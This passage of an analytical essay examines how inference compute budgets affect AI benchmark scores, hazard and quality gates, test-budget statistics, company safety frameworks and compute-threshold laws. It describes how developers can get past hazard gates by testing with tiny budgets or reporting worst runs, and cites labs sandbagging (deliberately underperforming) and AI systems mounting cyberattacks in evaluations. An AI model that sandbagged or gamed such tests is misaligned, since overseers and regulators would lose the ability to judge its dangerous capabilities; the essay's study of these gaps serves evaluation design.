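Competing buyers can't easily use the lower weight, because each would lose business to a rival that made full use of the scores. A regulator or a very large buyer would have to do it. The result also concerns rewards that vary gradually with the score, such as the size of a contract, and a single pass-or-fail cutoff has no weight to reduce. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) covers approval decisions, with an approval probability that can vary with the submitted score. In its model,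 the best rule may by design require applicants to submit inflated scores, much as the cutoff of 75 does.

Evidence from a real exam suggests the opposite. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. Raising the stakes widened the score gap between richer and poorer students, as expected if the rich bought more preparation. But it also made the scores better predictors of how students did at university.

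The theory allows for this result. In Frankel and Kartik's slides, the advice to reduce the weight reverses if the decision-maker mainly values the ability to respond to incentives. Something similar could happen in AI if the developers who can afford large test budgets also give their customers large budgets. A high score would then be a good guide to what customers get, despite being a poor guide to θ.

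Another model of benchmarks as incentives assumes away the problem of bought points. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, calculate how much weight a benchmark should give to each question when labs train their models to do well on it. In the simplest case, with one question, the best weight is

xw / (x + rs)

where x is how easily effort improves performance, w is how much society values the improvement, s is the noise in the result and r is the lab's dislike of risk. Easily improved questions get more weight because the model counts every gain in performance as a real one. If the cheapest way to improve were test compute that users won't pay for, those questions should get less weight.

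### Running the test again

A developer can also spend compute by running the whole benchmark several times and publishing the best result, which raises the score without improving the system users get. If chance moves each score by about 3 points, the best of 10 runs is on average 4.6 points above the system's true average, and the best of 100 is 7.5 points above it.

*Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) analyses the same problem for students who retake a college entrance test. Some universities count the best complete sitting. Others use "superscoring", which combines the best mathematics score and the best verbal score from any sitting. Both rules inflate scores, and superscoring inflates them more because lucky results in the two sections needn't come on the same day. With 3 points of luck in each of two equally weighted sections, and no change in preparation,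 a second sitting adds 1.2 points on average when the best sitting counts and 1.7 with superscoring.

Superscoring, which combines a student's best section scores across sittings, benefits students who can afford to retake the test. Ling and colleagues also find that it weakens the incentive to prepare for the first attempt. That effect has no close parallel in AI, since a finished model isn't trained between runs, but the statistical part of their analysis applies directly. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index similarly uses each model's best result on every benchmark.

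*Best vs. All* (2021) uses a simpler set-up that shows how much evidence is lost. Some students can take a test once and others twice, and each attempt gives an A or a B. Suppose strong students get an A on 70% of attempts and weak students on 30%. An A from a single attempt multiplies the odds that a student is strong by 2.3. If the student took the test twice and submitted the better result, an A multiplies those odds by only 1.8, because 51% of weak students would get at least one A in two attempts. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts produced an A can't tell which figure applies.

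A gate can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and using their average score. Requiring developers to report every run would also work, but only if someone can check that they did.

### When users pay for the compute

Developers also choose budgets after release, when customers pay for the compute. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which companies charge for the compute their models use and compete for customers by choosing how much to use. It assumes that more compute raises both the quality of an answer and the profit on it.

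In the opening example, a customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, and companies charge 25% more than their costs. The leading company has two options.

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Cost to the company | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Customer's benefit after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Company's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
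| Total benefit | $1.15 | $0.80 |

The leader's only rival can offer the customer at most 38 cents of benefit. The leader therefore wins the customer whether or not it uses high compute, and it chooses high compute, which quadruples its profit and reduces the total benefit by 35 cents. More generally, if customers always choose the best offer, the company that can make it uses as much compute as it can while still beating its rivals' best possible offers.

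The researchers simulated such markets with small open models, including nine from the Llama and Qwen families that answered school mathematics problems. Each simulated company could generate between 1 and 64 answers to a problem and submit the one a scoring model ranked highest. The companies adjusted their compute in turn until none could gain by changing only its own. At that point the total benefit was 16% below what the best choice of compute would have produced. With three reasoning models, the loss was about 0.6%.

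One proposed alternative is an auction. Each company states the quality it will deliver and a price, and a platform picks the offer with the greatest benefit to the customer. The customer pays the value of the winner's answers minus the benefit that the second-best offer would have given. Since the winner can't change the second-best offer, it profits most by choosing the amount of compute that maximises the value of its answers minus the cost of producing them.

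In the example, the leader would switch to low compute and the total benefit would rise to $1.15. The customer's benefit would fall from 55 cents to 50, and the company would keep the rest of the total. But in the simulations, customers' benefit rose by 29% with the nine ordinary models and by 2.8% with the reasoning models.

The figures depend on assumed profit margins and an assumed value for each point of accuracy, so they are better evidence that the incentive exists than of how large it is. The auction also needs a platform that can measure quality on tasks like the customer's, and Artola Velasco and colleagues warn that companies could collude.

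When developers choose the compute budget, there is another reason to judge systems at a quality gate on their scores net of cost, because extra compute then helps a developer only if it is worth its price. Subtracting cost is not useful at a hazard gate, because attackers would be the ones paying for the compute.

### Hazard gates need a minimum budget

At a hazard gate, the developer wants a low score and can get one by testing with less compute. The system in an earlier example gained 8 points for every tenfold increase in compute and scored 60 with 10 million tokens. A hazard cutoff of 54 should restrict it, but its developer can avoid the restriction by testing it with 1 million tokens and reporting 52. Lowering the cutoff to 50 wouldn't help, because the developer could then test with 100,000 tokens and report 44. With a small enough budget, no system can finish any task, so every system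 gets through any cutoff above zero.

The evaluator can fix this by setting a minimum test budget and checking that developers meet it. Developers who want low scores can't go below the minimum, so they will use exactly that amount, and everyone will test at the same known budget. The evaluator can then choose the cutoff for that budget. In the example, the cutoff is 54 at 10 million tokens.

The incentive is stronger on some tests than on others. In *Beyond Success Rate*, longer runs improved results on the Cybench hacking challenges because the agents had more chances to explore and recover from mistakes. Extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a set of defensive security tasks. A developer may therefore gain most from a small budget on tests that measure attacks.

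In that study, the researchers ran each agent once and then worked out from the record what it would have scored under lower spending limits. An evaluator with the full record of a large run can check a developer's reported score the same way, and can spot one that matches a much smaller budget.

A minimum token limit isn't enough, because a developer can still choose a low effort setting, use poor agent software or let the model stop early. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 98%, which shows how much such choices can matter. So the evaluator also has to fix the rest of the protocol, including the number of runs. Otherwise, a developer who wants a low score could submit the worst of ten runs.

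One convenient minimum budget for hazard tests is the largest budget behind any score the developer advertises. A company that tells customers what its system can do with 10 million tokens could hardly object to a hazard test at the same budget. This minimum wouldn't show what attackers could do by spending more, but it would stop developers from testing for hazards with a smaller budget than they use for marketing.

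The rule also has to specify what happens if the developer doesn't run the test. In *Test-Optional Admissions*, the college assumes a particular score for students who don't submit one, so students submit their own only if it is higher. Under a hazard gate, developers will instead submit a score only if it is lower than the one the regulator would assume. If the regulator assumes a score above the cutoff, a system stays restricted until its developer has paid for a full test. That test needn't be expensive. AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each, so one pass through its suite of 71 tasks would cost roughly $700.

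### Reputation and outside testing

Developers may behave better than they do in these models, because customers will stop trusting a company whose results they can't reproduce, and outsiders run their own tests.

Outside testing clearly helps when the tester sets the budget. McFadyen and colleagues report that Epoch AI runs FrontierMath with a limit of 1 million tokens, ten times its earlier limit, regardless of the budget the developer would have preferred. But they note that the TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro leaderboards specify no token limits.

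Withholding a compute budget should hurt a developer's reputation. Developers who got a good score with little compute have every reason to publish their budgets, so readers should suspect that an unpublished budget was large. That would push the developer with the next-smallest budget to publish, and so on until nearly everyone did. *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, by Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, makes the same prediction about students applying to colleges that make test scores optional, if the colleges judge each application purely on the evidence it contains. In practice, 43% of students who used the main American application system in 2022–23 submitted no score. One explanation is that students believed colleges' promises not to penalise them.

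Not all AI budgets are public. Most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit. Many readers evidently accept a score without one, so a developer loses little by leaving it out. But some of those sources were leaderboards and benchmark papers, so the count is only indirect evidence of what developers disclose.

Haupt and colleagues cite research showing that labs distort published rankings by reporting selectively, training on test questions, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Concern for reputation hasn't prevented these practices. It is harder to establish whether developers also adjust inference budgets to get past deployment gates, because a small budget can just as easily reflect thrift or habit.

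Reputation probably protects quality gates better than hazard gates, because a company that buys a disappointing system finds out within weeks and can complain or switch. If a hazard test used too little compute, the error may go unnoticed until someone uses the system to cause harm.

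## Choosing a test budget and estimating what lies beyond it

Evaluators who set a minimum budget for hazard tests have to decide how large it should be, as do companies testing systems for their own staff. The table compares five possible standards. It assumes a benchmark of 100 tasks, one run of each, and a price of $0.20 per million tokens, roughly the rate AISI paid for its 50-million-token cyber runs. The budgets are only examples.

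| Standard | Example budget per task | Cost of one pass | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user's budget | 100,000 tokens | $2 | Quality gate |
| Lowest cost per success | 10 million | $200 | Estimating what an attack costs |
| Minimum informative budget | 50 million | $1,000 | Hazard gate |
| Well-funded attacker's budget | 1 billion | $20,000 | Hazard gate |
| Plateau | Unknown beforehand | Unknown beforehand | Hazard gate, if the curve flattens |

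### Five possible standards

The ordinary user's budget suits a quality gate because the test then measures the performance users will get. A company can work out this budget from its own bills, but testing at the mean can overstate performance. Suppose half the staff use 10,000 tokens per task, the other half use 1 million, and each tenfold increase adds 8 points to the score. The mean budget is 505,000 tokens, and the score at that budget is 5.6 points higher than the staff's average score. A test at 100,000 tokens, halfway between the two groups on a log scale, would match that average.

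For a hazard gate, the obvious test budget is what a well-funded attacker would spend, but nobody knows that figure, and testing costs much more than attacking. An attacker who uses a billion tokens on one target pays about $200. A tester who runs each of 100 tasks five times at that budget pays $100,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. Still, AISI mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, and made progress that earlier models couldn't.

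Testing up to the plateau avoids guessing anyone's budget. This takes little compute when the plateau comes early, as on HealthBench. But some curves never flatten, and the tester can't tell whether one will without doing the runs. For a quality gate, a plateau score overstates the quality users will get unless they also use enough compute to reach the plateau.

AISI is working on a standard called the minimum informative budget, which depends on whether a model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve at least sometimes, has stopped growing. Suppose a model can sometimes solve 40 of 100 tasks with 20 million tokens, and can solve the same 40 more reliably with 50 million. Its score is still rising, but the extra tokens add no new tasks. For a hazard gate, 20 million tokens may then be enough to show what the model can do. The standard is also meant to distinguish weak models from models that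 ran out of tokens.

But reach can stay flat as the token budget grows and then rise again. Completing The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, took at least 30 million tokens, so a tester who tried 5, 10 and 20 million would have seen no completions at any of those budgets and might have concluded that more tokens wouldn't help. Counting how many steps the model completed would have been a better guide.

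AISI also suggests finding the budget at which each success costs the least. Very small budgets waste money on runs that stop too soon, and very large ones waste it on runs that have already gone wrong, so AISI expects the cost per success to fall at first and then rise. For example, suppose runs with limits of 1, 10 and 50 million tokens cost $0.20, $2 and $10, and succeed 1%, 25% and 60% of the time. Each success then costs $20, $8 and about $17, so the tester would choose the middle budget. But a hazard gate that used this budget would record a 25% success rate for a model that can reach 60%, and an attacker with one valuable target would pay the extra $8 per run.

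### Projecting from cheaper runs

When testing at the right budget is too expensive, a tester can measure scores at smaller budgets and extrapolate to the larger one. Noam Brown of OpenAI proposes that evaluators do this and state how uncertain the extrapolation is. AISI is developing methods for it, but still lists as an open question whether results at small budgets can predict results at large ones.

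Suppose a model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 38% with 10 million. If the curve is straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute, it gains 8 points per tenfold increase, and a billion tokens is two more tenfold increases. The projected score is

38 + 2 × (38 − 30) = 54%

This is the same as three times the second score minus twice the first, so the projection also multiplies the errors in the two scores. If each has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the projection is

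√(3² + 2²) × 2 = 7.2 points

The 95% range is about ±14 points, or 40% to 68%, even if the curve is perfectly straight.

A standard error of 2 points requires about 550 runs at each budget. At $0.20 per million tokens, the two sets of runs cost about $1,200 together, while 550 runs of a billion tokens each would cost $110,000. The range narrows to about ±7 points if the tester reads both scores from the same runs. Every run that has succeeded by 1 million tokens also counts as a success at 10 million, so the two errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel.

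A third set of 550 runs, with 100 million tokens each, would cost another $11,000 and narrow the original range from ±14 points to ±6. Repeating the two cheaper sets enough times to narrow the range equally would cost about $5,500. But only the larger runs could show whether the curve bends.

All five of the curves below pass exactly through 30% and 38%.

| Curve above 10 million tokens | Score at 100 million | Score at 1 billion |
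|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 46% | 54% |
| Power law (each tenfold increase multiplies the score by 1.27) | 48% | 61% |
| Each gain is half the previous one | 42% | 44% |
| Plateau | 38% | 38% |
| Straight line plus a late jump | 46% | 74% |

In the last row, a fifth of the tasks each need about 300 million tokens. Jumps like this are plausible because, as Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found, successful runs on one task tend to use similar numbers of tokens. The plateau and the jump both fall outside the range of 40% to 68%. Runs with 100 million tokens would probably reveal the plateau, since 38% is well below the expected 46%. They wouldn't reveal the jump, because the score would still be exactly on the straight line.

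METR's note lists the straight line and the power law as common patterns, but says there may be no consistent pattern. Redwood Research expects time horizons to grow in proportion to spending only at first. If so, a tester who measured only that early growth would project a horizon that is much too long.

The hazard gate should use the upper end of the projected range, and the quality gate should use the lower end. If the hazard cutoff is 60% at a billion tokens and the projection is 54% with a range extending to 68%, a cautious regulator would restrict the system or pay for larger runs. To allow for curvature, the tester could apply the same method to older models that already have results from large runs and measure the projection errors. That works only if new models' curves bend in similar ways.

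### What it takes to trust a curve

Picking a budget from a measured accuracy curve is risky even without projecting beyond it, because the point that looks best may do so only by chance. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate how much testing it takes to guard against this. They study systems that generate k answers to a question and submit the one that a scoring method ranks highest. The curve shows accuracy at each k, for example from 1 to 64.

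Drawing this curve for 100 questions takes 6,400 answers, 64 per question. The estimate has no systematic error, but chance makes some points too high and others too low. A tester who wants to choose a budget after seeing the curve needs a band that contains the true curve at all 64 budgets at once. The tester can then rule out any budget whose upper limit is below another budget's lower limit. With a fixed sample size, a 95% band of ±3.1 points takes 192,000 answers, 30 times as many as drawing the curve.

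Most of that variance comes from choosing questions at random. If a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, its score varies from one random sample of questions to another, but asking every question once always gives 50%. In Sarkar and Baichoo's data, differences between questions accounted for about three quarters of the variance with 64 answers.

Their method, the paired audit, removes this part of the variance by asking every question twice in each cycle, with fresh answers. To measure the chance variation that remains, it compares the two results for each question, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the probability of a right answer is p, the squared difference between the two results averages 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single result. The band narrows sooner when the pairs disagree less. Once the band is narrow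 enough at the largest budgets, the audit also stops generating full sets of 64 answers.

In a test on 100 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering, the paired audit needed 79,133 answers instead of 192,000, which cut the cost from $4.61 to $1.91. But the method doesn't always save money. For a band of ±6.3 points, it needed more answers than the cheapest alternative on all 185 existing datasets the researchers tried, because its first cycle alone took more answers than a simpler design needed.

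The tester also has to certify the curve that matches real use. With 64 attempts, coverage reached 96.0%, but the model's most confident answers were right only 76.7% of the time.

The band covers only the budgets in the audit, so a curve certified up to 64 answers gives no guarantee at 65. The low cost also depends on answers being short, at a small fraction of a cent each.

For agents, whose runs cost far more, another formula in the paper is more practical. It applies when a curve counts a task as solved from the first success onwards. If each run uses a task drawn at random, n runs give a band of

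± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

at every budget at once, where δ is the accepted chance that the band misses the curve somewhere. Sarkar and Baichoo use it for numbers of attempts, but it works equally well for tokens. With δ = 5%, a band of ±10 points takes 185 runs, or about $1,850 at $10 per run, and a band of ±5 points takes 738 runs, or about $7,400. The number of budgets on the curve makes no difference.

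### Stopping when the score is clear

Testers can also save money by not repeating runs once the score is clear. In August 2026, AISI's *Optimal stopping* announced optstop, a free tool for this. It calculates how many runs to do, but the tester still sets the token limit for each run.

As results come in, optstop calculates a range that should contain the model's true score with 97% probability. It stops testing when the range is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 points, or when more runs no longer narrow it. It applies a similar rule to each task, so it doesn't keep rerunning tasks that the model solves every time. The tasks have to be in random order, because otherwise the early results might come mostly from easy ones.

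*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and 10 repeats. Every test ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, averaging 81%, and would have changed the score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The savings were larger for tests with fractional marks than for pass-or-fail tests, where each result carries less information.

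An 81% saving would let a tester give each remaining run about five times as many tokens for the same money. At 8 points per tenfold increase in tokens, that would reveal almost 6 more points of capability. But the nine settings used exam questions and writing tasks, and agent tests will probably save less because they often have fewer tasks and repeats to cut. In a separate simulation, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so a score close to a cutoff should get more runs than the tool recommends.

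For a hazard gate, the main danger is stopping before a rare success. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 runs has a 61% chance of failing the first 100. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats its range as five times wider than it is, so it tests for longer. This safeguard wasn't tested in the nine settings, where the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately. Before relying on optstop, evaluators can also do what Pilditch did and run a full test while the tool only records its decisions, to see whether it would miss rare successes on their own tasks.

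### Scaling beyond the training budget

Choosing a test budget would be easier if there were a point beyond which extra compute couldn't help. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) explains why some models had such a point and newer ones may not.

Developers limit how much compute a reasoning model can use on each task during training. In one kind of scaling, extra compute helps only up to that limit when the model is tested. A model that never used more than 100,000 tokens per task in training would gain nothing from being allowed a million. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 scaled this way. In the other kind, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, the score keeps rising at budgets larger than any the model used in training. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only in the past year, perhaps only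 in some fields.

A single unusually long training task shouldn't change which kind of scaling a model has. Tillman therefore draws the line at N, the compute per task below which 99% of the training compute falls. Two numbers describe what happens beyond it. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. The slope, p, compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain that the curve below N would predict:

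score at budget c = f(N) + p × (f(c) − f(N))

where f is the curve fitted to budgets below N. In the earlier example, suppose N is 10 million tokens and f is the straight line, so f gives 38% at N and 54% at a billion. If the model actually scores 46% at a billion tokens, p is 0.5.

Tillman argues that compute extrapolation makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities, because a test at N no longer shows everything that longer reasoning could achieve. No budget is clearly large enough, and Tillman expects that many models will have no ceiling, or one between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times N. Low-budget runs also become a less reliable guide, because p is unknown until someone tests beyond N. The developer can't learn p from training records, since the model hardly ever worked at budgets beyond N. Outside testers usually don't even know N, and a developer could easily help them by publishing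 it.

Hazard tests already lacked a natural stopping point, because an attacker who can check the result could always make more independent attempts. Extrapolating over compute also covers tasks that need one long piece of work, which many short attempts would never complete.

### Why a verdict expires

Testers set budgets in tokens, but attackers and customers set theirs in dollars and can buy more tokens with the same money as prices fall. A verdict that was right at the time of the test can therefore become wrong.

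Suppose a regulator worries about attackers who can afford a billion tokens per task. A system would score 62 at that budget, which is below the hazard cutoff of 70. If it gains 8 points for every tenfold increase, it will reach 70 once the same attackers can afford 10 billion tokens. In general,

time until the verdict expires = (cutoff − score) / g × time for prices to fall tenfold

where g is the gain per tenfold increase. If prices halved every six months, a tenfold fall would take about 20 months, and so would the expiry of this verdict. For a system that scored 66, it would take 10 months.

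Rejections at a quality gate also become outdated. A system that scores 44 with a company's budget of 100,000 tokens fails a gate of 50. After a tenfold fall in prices, the company can buy 1 million tokens for the same money, and the system passes with a score of 52.

METR's note quotes research by Gundlach and colleagues, who find that the price of any fixed level of capability falls dramatically over time, although reaching the frontier still takes more and more spending.

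Some attacks that seem to require a well-funded group are already cheap to attempt. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's hardest simulated network, with the model's safeguards off, had a median cost of $168. Almost any attacker could afford this, so a limit based on what ordinary users spend would leave a poor safety margin. Testing at this level is also affordable. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 runs, which come to about $2,000 at the median cost.

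Restricting a system also becomes less effective as competitors catch up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tests, compared with six to ten months in 2025. AISI warns that open models may not match the latest jumps in closed models as quickly. If they do catch up that quickly, restricting a closed model will delay public access to its abilities by only about half a year.

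With a closed model, a regulator can require a new test whenever prices have halved, and the developer can add safeguards if the model fails. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the first test has to allow for future prices. If prices halve every six months, attackers can afford 64 times as many tokens after three years. A tester who can't pay for runs that long could instead lower the hazard cutoff by about 14 points, assuming scores still rise 8 points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

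Time may become a tighter limit than money. Noam Brown points out that agents may come to run for longer than the interval between model releases, so a tester couldn't finish a full-length test before the next model came out. This is not yet a problem for tasks like the simulated network, where GPT-6.2 Astra spent five hours, according to Constantin's article. At the same speed, a run with 100 times as many tokens would take three weeks, and one with 1,000 times as many would take almost seven months. Extra money would let the tester run more attempts in parallel, but it wouldn't make a single long attempt finish much sooner. If full-length tests outlasted the release interval, evaluators would have to decide from unfinished runs and projections to budgets that no finished run had reached.

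## What companies, laws and leaderboards say about budgets

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy for handling dangerous models, and all three policies depend on judging what a model can do. Lawmakers have mostly relied instead on how much computation a developer used to train the model, which leaves out the computation users later use to run it.

### Company frameworks

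OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical need them even during development.

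OpenAI wants its tests to show how much an attacker could get out of a model. Its testers use the settings that make the model most capable, a version that almost never refuses, and the best agent software available. But its testing rules don't specify a budget in tokens, dollars or time. Choosing the highest effort setting doesn't fix the budget, because testers still decide how long a run may last and how many runs to do.

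A spending figure would fit naturally in the threat model, OpenAI's description of who might cause a given harm and how. For biological weapons, the High threshold concerns novices with a basic technical background. If OpenAI also stated how much such a person could spend, testers would have a budget. For cybersecurity, the High threshold includes models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. As written, it doesn't distinguish between a successful attack that costs $200 and one that costs $200,000.

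The budget matters most in the automated tests that every covered model undergoes before release. OpenAI sets a score for these tests in advance, called an indicative threshold. When a model exceeds it, the company's Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper tests by experts. The group may recommend no further action for a model that scores below the threshold, so a model that does so only because its runs were too short might never get the deeper tests.

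OpenAI partly guards against this by treating any single test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, repeats the principle and also gives no inference budget. OpenAI says there that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a lower bound can't do this by itself. Suppose a model scores 52 with 1 million tokens, the cutoff is 60, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points. An attacker who uses 100 times as much compute gets a score of 68. To clear the model, the tester needs either a budget as large as the attacker's or a safety margin of 16 points. OpenAI promises appropriate safety margins without giving their size. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

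Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its safety report on each of its most capable models, and it sees no need to if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. Cheaper inference lets attackers do more with a model without changing the model itself. Whether that counts as a change in capabilities depends on which meaning of "capability" OpenAI intends.

In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, after early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI's announcement covers monitoring, alignment and the security of research computers, but doesn't mention test budgets. The company had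 expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold. But its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, rated Astra Critical while still linking to the April 2025 version of the framework.

Anthropic's policy originally tied each capability level to a set of safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers risk reports and outside review of them. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request such a review, and it can also approve the reviewers. A reviewer with access to the test records could check the inference budget used for each result.

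Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. Google DeepMind's summary page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, commits the company to checking for these levels throughout a model's life. This is especially useful for inference compute, because a released model can reach a new level without further training if users start to use more compute on each task.

### Laws that count training compute

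Computer scientists count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) lists the main legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP and also considers the company's revenue. A US executive order under President Biden, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

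Training compute is fixed once training ends, so a threshold on it applies to a model in the same way whether users spend a cent or $1,000 on a task. Ord argues that extra inference could make a model below the threshold perform as well as models above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute.

Few people could afford that for everyday work, but an attacker may need only a handful of successes. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times as much compute costs $100. A company with a million tasks would pay $100 million, while someone with ten tasks would pay $1,000. Ord therefore expects the threat to come at first from people who use many times the usual compute on a few important tasks.

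*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compares how the EU AI Act, the rescinded US order and the UK's emerging code of practice deal with inference, and finds that none of them addresses it. The comparison leaves out SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Ansari and Ord seem to disagree about the EU because they describe different steps. Ansari's verdict concerns the Act's threshold, which counts only training compute and determines which models have extra duties. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet those duties, requires them to account for inference compute. A model above the threshold should therefore get a test that allows for inference, but a model below it may get no such test, however well it would do with a large inference budget.

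European regulators can get around this because Article 51 of the Act lets the EU's AI Office place a model in the stricter category based on its capabilities. Ord thinks regulators could rely more on capability tests run with large inference budgets, but says California's SB 53 doesn't allow the same approach.

Developers can also use large amounts of inference to produce training data for the next model, and if they use that model only internally, the public may not learn how capable it is. Ord says the EU threshold brings oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market. Ansari cites legal research arguing that the Act also covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but says nobody has worked out what this means for inference.

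GovAI describes companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the safety framework that SB 53 requires. If a framework used this way names no test budget, the company's compliance document doesn't name one either.

### How much inference replaces training

In August 2026, MIRI published an estimate of how much extra inference compute makes up for less training. A fellow at the institute compared public results for many models and estimated that cutting training compute tenfold requires roughly 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude).

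The token counts behind this figure give a lower rate. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million, which is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The table compares these rates with two that Ord gives, one from Ord's own example and one from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that ten times the inference is worth between 3 and 10 times the training.

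| Estimate | Extra inference to match 10 times the training | Extra inference to match 1,000 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's range | 10 to 125 times | 1,000 to 1.9 million times |
| Ord's example | 22 times | 10,000 times |
| MIRI's stated rate | 25 times | 16,000 times |
| MIRI's token counts | 14 times | 3,000 times |

The last column assumes that the exchange rate is constant over the whole range and that scores never level off. MIRI's data suggest that scores do level off. In every half-year of releases it examined, gains shrank as models used more tokens and eventually stopped. Ord accepts that such plateaus are common but notes that developers keep finding ways to delay them. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

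When more inference makes up for less training, the computation used for inference may grow less than the number of tokens. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so it does less arithmetic for each token. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about a third of the size. The 14-fold increase in tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much computation.

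The exchange rate also varies with the task. MIRI compared two open models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher on every benchmark. When both models were switched from low to high reasoning effort, the larger one gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents in conversations with customers.

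These figures are weak evidence about a long attack on a computer network. If the token counts cover the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond once each, even the less-trained models used only about 8,000 tokens per question, while AISI allows 50 million for each cyber task. MIRI also had few runs to compare, relied on outside estimates of training compute for most closed models, and didn't study repeated attempts, which attackers who can check their own results would probably use first.

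### Training compute as a first screen

Ord, MIRI and Ansari all think training thresholds are still worth having. Ord's reason is that heavily trained models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably continue to be the ones with the most training. MIRI's data support this, since models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. (MIRI has proposed an international agreement that relies on training thresholds, so it has some stake in the answer.)

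Training compute has another advantage, because developers may have an incentive to lower their test scores. They can do that by setting a small token limit, but the limit doesn't change how much computation went into training. A regulator can also apply the training-compute threshold before anyone has run a test.

Developers can still stay below the threshold, and Ansari lists four ways from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model that is already trained, and using more inference. Ansari concludes that thresholds are necessary but not sufficient, and that they work best for picking out models to examine more closely.

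The training-compute threshold for a first screen should depend on how much inference attackers can use. Suppose a regulator wants to examine any model that could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and run at an ordinary inference budget, and that attackers can spend 100 times that budget. At MIRI's stated rate, each tenfold increase in training compute is equivalent to 10^1.4 times as much inference. Using 100 times the inference would therefore replace about 27 times the training compute (10^(2/1.4)), so the threshold should be about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the exponent is 1.2, as the token counts suggest, the threshold should be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

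A lower threshold catches more harmless models, but that is tolerable if those models then face a test rather than a restriction. One pass through AISI's suite of cyber tasks costs about $700, very little compared with training a large model. A threshold that leads straight to a ban or a long list of duties would need to be higher, and would miss more of the models that become dangerous with extra inference compute.

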